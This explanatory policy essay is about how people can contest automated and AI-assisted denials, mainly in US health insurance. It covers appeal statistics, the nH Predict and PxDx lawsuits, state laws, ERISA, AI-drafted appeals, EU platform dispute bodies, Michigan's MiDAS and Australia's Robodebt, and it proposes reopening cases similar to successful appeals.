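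- **Fresh evidence.** The reviewer should look for what the system lacked, because rereading the same 40 documents would repeat the agent's mistake.
- **A record of the review.** Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, asks for records of what reviewers actually considered.

Colorado's August draft would also bar automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. This would stop an insurer from checking one agent's decision with another agent that misses the same things. But a total ban could be counterproductive if it prevented a reviewer from using software to find twelve missing documents. A ban on showing the reviewer another automated recommendation would address the main danger.

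The ICO wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. Publishing the rate would let outsiders monitor it too, but a low rate is ambiguous. Suppose two insurers each review 1,000 appeals and reverse 60. At the first, 60 denials were wrong and the reviewers found them all. At the second, 300 were wrong and the reviewers missed 240. To tell the insurers apart, a regulator could add to each insurer's appeals some denials that independent doctors have already judged wrong, and measure how many of these the reviewers reverse.

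### Individual rights or regulation of the whole system

Even excellent human reviewers help only the people who appeal. Suppose an insurer's AI agents wrongly deny treatment to 2,000 of 100,000 people whose requests should be approved. If 5% of those 2,000 appeal and reviewers correct 80% of the denials they see, 80 people get their treatment. Halving the agents' error rate would spare 1,000 people a wrongful denial. The people least likely to appeal may also be the sickest or the poorest, so a system that relies on appeals can leave them worst off.

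Calculations like this support regulating the system as a whole, through testing, audits and limits on error. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better than a right to a human one. Most American proposals have likewise favoured impact assessments and audits over individual rights.

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They start from the principle that people should be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect them. High average accuracy does not satisfy this principle, because a patient whom the agent wrongly refuses is not helped by its being right 98% of the time.

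Kaminski and Urban accept that court-style hearings cannot handle millions of automated decisions, so they examine systems in which private companies process disputes in bulk. One is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets American credit card holders dispute a charge in writing. The card company has to investigate by a fixed deadline and generally cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Another is the procedure for removing copyrighted material from websites, under which a platform usually restores a post only if the person who posted it objects to the removal. The comparison suggests that who bears the loss during a dispute matters as much as who reviews it. Colorado's August draft would suspend an adverse decision during the review "where possible". For the stroke patient, suspending the denial would have to mean starting rehabilitation while the insurer reconsiders, because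 a correct decision 45 days later might come too late.

The insurer can also correct denials without waiting for appeals. It could send a random sample of denials to independent reviewers, reverse those that are wrong and report the error rate to the regulator. This would help some patients who are too ill to appeal, and it would show whether uncontested denials are any more accurate than contested ones.

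## What happens when automated denials are appealed

The most complete figures on appeals come from health insurance in the United States. In 2024, about 33 million people, most of them over 65, were enrolled in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the government pays private insurers to provide public Medicare coverage. Nearly all of them need their insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, for at least some services.

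*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%), and insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000 of those (80.7%). If a tenth of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed were wrong, about 360,000 errors went uncorrected, almost as many as were corrected on appeal.

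### Why the success rate is not an error rate

The reversal of four in five appealed denials doesn't show that four in five of all denials are wrong, because the denials people appeal probably differ from the rest. A doctor who thinks a request is hopeless has little reason to spend an hour arguing for it. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a required document.

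On their own, the 2024 figures leave the error rate almost completely open. Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. Reversed denials make up 11.5% × 80.7%, or 9.3%, of all denials. If a share *x* of the unappealed denials was wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong is

9.3% + (88.5% × *x*).

This is 9.3% if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, 18.1% if a tenth were, and 97.8% if all were.

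Narrowing the range requires reviewing denials whether or not anyone appealed them. For a 2022 report, the Inspector General of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is small and old, but it shows that a low error rate among denials can coexist with a high success rate on appeal. If the same share of denials was wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests, many more than they reversed.

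Success rates are just as hard to interpret for individual companies. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may deny requests carelessly, or it may review appeals more generously than Kaiser does.

A federal rule now makes insurers in several programmes publish their prior authorization figures. The programmes include Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first set of figures, for 2025, from the largest insurers.

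| Programme | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Automatic independent review if the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 43% | No |

The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from the earlier 80.7%. Automatic independent review may explain part of the gap between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid. The Inspector General has suggested that it gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to check their own denials carefully before an outsider does. It can't explain the whole gap, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, where it faced no automatic review, while the other large Medicaid insurers reversed between 22% and 48%.

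None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest. Insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, the service refused or the reason for a reversal, so a company that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning for some task. To learn whether AI makes denials better or worse, a regulator would need the reversal rate for denials that an AI system recommended and the error rate in a random sample of those denials.

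### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Two long-running lawsuits concern software simpler than an agent. nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

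The family's lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would be little help in judging how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

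UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. The company says that its care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial.

Even if that account is accurate, the software could still decide the outcome. Potter, a former insurance executive turned industry critic, points to internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If the plaintiffs can prove that such a target shaped denials, that would matter more than whose name is on the denial letters.

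The judge has dismissed most of the claims. The remaining ones are based on contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. This is a weak basis for accountability, since another insurer could avoid such a claim by leaving that promise out of its plan documents.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that would show how staff used nH Predict. According to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*), the order covers documents analysing the tool, records of how the company evaluated and paid the reviewers, and papers from its internal AI review board. The plaintiffs did not get the source code, but that probably matters less than it seems, because the dispute is about how people used the prediction.

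In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group still denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

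### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software checks whether the treatment on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that company doctors then rejected the mismatches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple matching tool that does not use AI, and that it cannot block treatment because it checks bills after treatment.

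InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that a judge has narrowed this case too, accepting Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Denial letters rarely name the software used, so patients may have to sue before they can find out whether the system they are suing over handled their claim.

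Two plaintiffs remain in the case against Cigna. In the August *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they and Cigna asked the court to set deadlines of 29 October for requesting class certification and January 2027 for Cigna's response. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. Neither the nH Predict nor the PxDx litigation has yet established whether the denials were unlawful.

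### Laws that require a clinician to say no

By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes further state laws on AI in healthcare passed during the year. These laws most often require a licensed clinician, not software, to make any adverse decision on medical grounds. California's 2024 statute, summarised in Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*, requires a qualified practitioner to review such decisions. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary.

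A rule like this would stop the insurer in the stroke case from letting its agent send denials unreviewed. It might change little at UnitedHealth, which says physicians already make every denial, or at Cigna, where doctors allegedly signed off on denials in bulk. A doctor who reads only the agent's summary could technically comply with the rule and still miss the physiotherapist's note.

Some states go further. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorisation to base decisions on the patient's own clinical history, Utah requires them to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. The Texas power looks the most useful, because an inspector could compare the time a doctor spent on each denial with the length of the file. Most of these laws cover only judgements about medical need, so they may not apply to an agent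 that denies a claim because it misread the plan's list of excluded services.

Medicare is expanding the use of AI in such decisions. Its traditional, government-run part has required prior authorisation for very few services, but in January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, technology companies use AI to review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators.

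The pilot's rules require a clinician to make each refusal, but the companies have a financial interest in refusing because they earn a share of the spending they avert. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals. These figures will be a poor basis for judging the pilot's results because the refusals concerned a different mix of services.

### What federal benefits law leaves out

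State protections do not reach many people who get insurance through work. Employer coverage insures 156 million people, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) exempts an employer's plan from most state insurance law if the employer pays the claims itself, as KFF explains, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. These workers still have federal rights to a "full and fair" review and then an external review, but regulators have not said what a full and fair review requires when AI is involved.

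ERISA also limits what a patient can win. A court can order the plan to pay the benefit it owed, and sometimes legal fees, but generally not damages for harm the delay caused, such as losing the use of an arm while waiting for rehabilitation. If a plan wrongly refuses $20,000 of treatment to each of 100 patients, and 12 of them challenge the refusal and win, the plan pays $240,000 of the $2 million it owed.

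The law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way round this, which *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews favourably. States would regulate the software as a product instead of regulating the plan. Vendors would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue them. Oliva argues that ERISA has never displaced general product-safety law, even when a benefit plan buys the product, but concedes that courts might disagree. If they did, the proposal would still cover the plans that states can already regulate, and it would put the duty on the company best placed to fix the software.

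### Appeals written by AI

Patients and doctors now use AI to write appeals. A language model can draft an argument in minutes from the denial letter, the medical records and the plan's rules. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned the same demand, the model can reuse the reasoning from that ruling, which few patients would find themselves.

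Making appeals easier should correct more errors, even if a smaller share of appeals succeeds. If the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appeal rose from 11.5% to 30%, insurers would receive about 1.2 million appeals a year. Many would be weaker than today's, so the success rate would probably fall. Even a 50% success rate would mean about 615,000 reversals, compared with 380,000 in 2024.

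A fluent letter can also contain invented studies or symptoms, which could make the reviewer distrust an honest patient. A model also cannot cite a document it wasn't given. The stroke patient's letter might make an eloquent case for rehabilitation but omit that 12 hospital documents were missing. To find that out, the patient would need the claim file, which contains the notes and records the insurer used. Most Americans who face a denial can ask for it, and ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* generates the request. But the insurer has about 30 days to supply the file, and most of the twenty days of rehabilitation would have been useful before then.

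Many insurers responded publicly to criticism of automation by pledging in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials that depend on clinical questions, and a group of them promised more real-time approvals by 2027. Neither promise addresses a large increase in machine-written appeals. An insurer that receives three times as many appeals will be tempted to have an AI agent read them, and the patient's argument may then go back to the same kind of system that refused the request.

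### Outside bodies for decisions by online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU two routes of appeal when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. They can complain to the platform, which cannot decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform generally pays the body's fees, and users pay little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide.

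According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in September 2025 that it had issued more than 1,500 decisions and that over three-quarters went against the platform. That count includes default decisions, which it issues when a platform doesn't send the disputed content. The higher figure therefore partly reflects platforms' failure to cooperate, just as a high reversal rate in health insurance may partly reflect missing paperwork.

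The dispute bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, which must engage in good faith but can decline to restore a post. Medicare Advantage insurers, by contrast, must comply when an independent reviewer overrules them, unless they appeal further. Dispute bodies earn fees from cases and users choose which body to approach, so a body with a reputation for siding with users may attract more work. Regulators could check for this bias by giving the same sample of cases to several bodies and comparing their decisions. Even if every body is impartial, together they handle only a few thousand cases a year, a tiny fraction of the moderation decisions that platforms make, many of them by software.

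### Michigan and Australia

Two government systems kept running even after people won appeals against their decisions. Michigan's MiDAS, introduced in October 2013, checked unemployment claims for fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, calculated whether people on welfare had been overpaid.

Both relied on averaging income, Australia from annual tax records and Michigan from employers' quarterly reports. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and honestly reports no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income over the 13 fortnights on benefits.

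MiDAS sent the people it suspected a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Claimants whose appeals reached a judge often won, but each ruling cancelled only one finding and did not change the software. Others learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed.

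Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court. When the state re-examined its decisions, it found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of roughly 22,600 findings in which a person was involved. Many errors therefore remained even with a person in the process. The gap between the two rates doesn't show how many errors staff prevented, because the two groups of cases may have differed. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

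In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. He decided several more cases the same way. His reasoning applied to every debt based on averaged income alone, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not appeal to a higher body, whose decision would have been public. It complied in the individual cases and kept sending debt notices to other people.

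When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which removed the basis for a ruling. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in Deanna Amato's case. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. Giving each successful appellant a proper remedy had helped the scheme continue, because paying one person cost the government far less than stopping it.

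### Reopening similar cases

The obvious remedy is to have a successful appeal also help people who did not appeal. This requires a rule for deciding when a reversal is evidence that other denials were wrong, since many reversals are not. If the stroke patient wins because a document search timed out, every denial that followed a timeout is suspect, but a win based on a new scan gives the insurer no reason to doubt its other denials.

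An insurer could apply such a rule in five steps:

1. The reviewer records why the denial was wrong, choosing from a fixed list that separates new evidence from faults such as a failed search or a misread rule.
2. If the fault could have affected others, the insurer suspends automated denials of that kind.
3. It searches its decision records for every case with the same feature.
4. Reviewers reconsider those cases without waiting for an appeal, and may change them only in the patient's favour.
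5. The insurer tells the regulator how many cases it found, how many it reversed and what it changed in the system.

Suppose the search finds 600 denials that followed a timeout, and reviewers conclude that 240 were wrong. If patients had appealed 11.5% of those 240, appeals would have reached about 28 of them. Reopening the cases also reaches the other 212, but an insurer that never stored failed searches in its decision records could not find these patients.

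The main objection is cost, which is a fair concern when a fault affects hundreds of thousands of small bills. In that case, a regulator could allow the insurer to pay them all without individual review, or to review a random sample and pay the whole group if most of the sampled denials were wrong. Delay is harder to put right, because the insurer can reimburse a patient who paid for rehabilitation privately but cannot give back the weeks that another patient went without it. The remedy therefore has to include compensation if it is to be worth much to the people worst affected.

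Someone other than the insurer also needs the power to start the process. The US Labor Department has shown that this is possible under ERISA. According to KFF, it accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging each one. The case led to a fund for people whose claims had been improperly denied, KFF reports. A defendant can end an individual's lawsuit by paying that person, as Australia tried to do with Masterton, but can't end a regulator's case that way.
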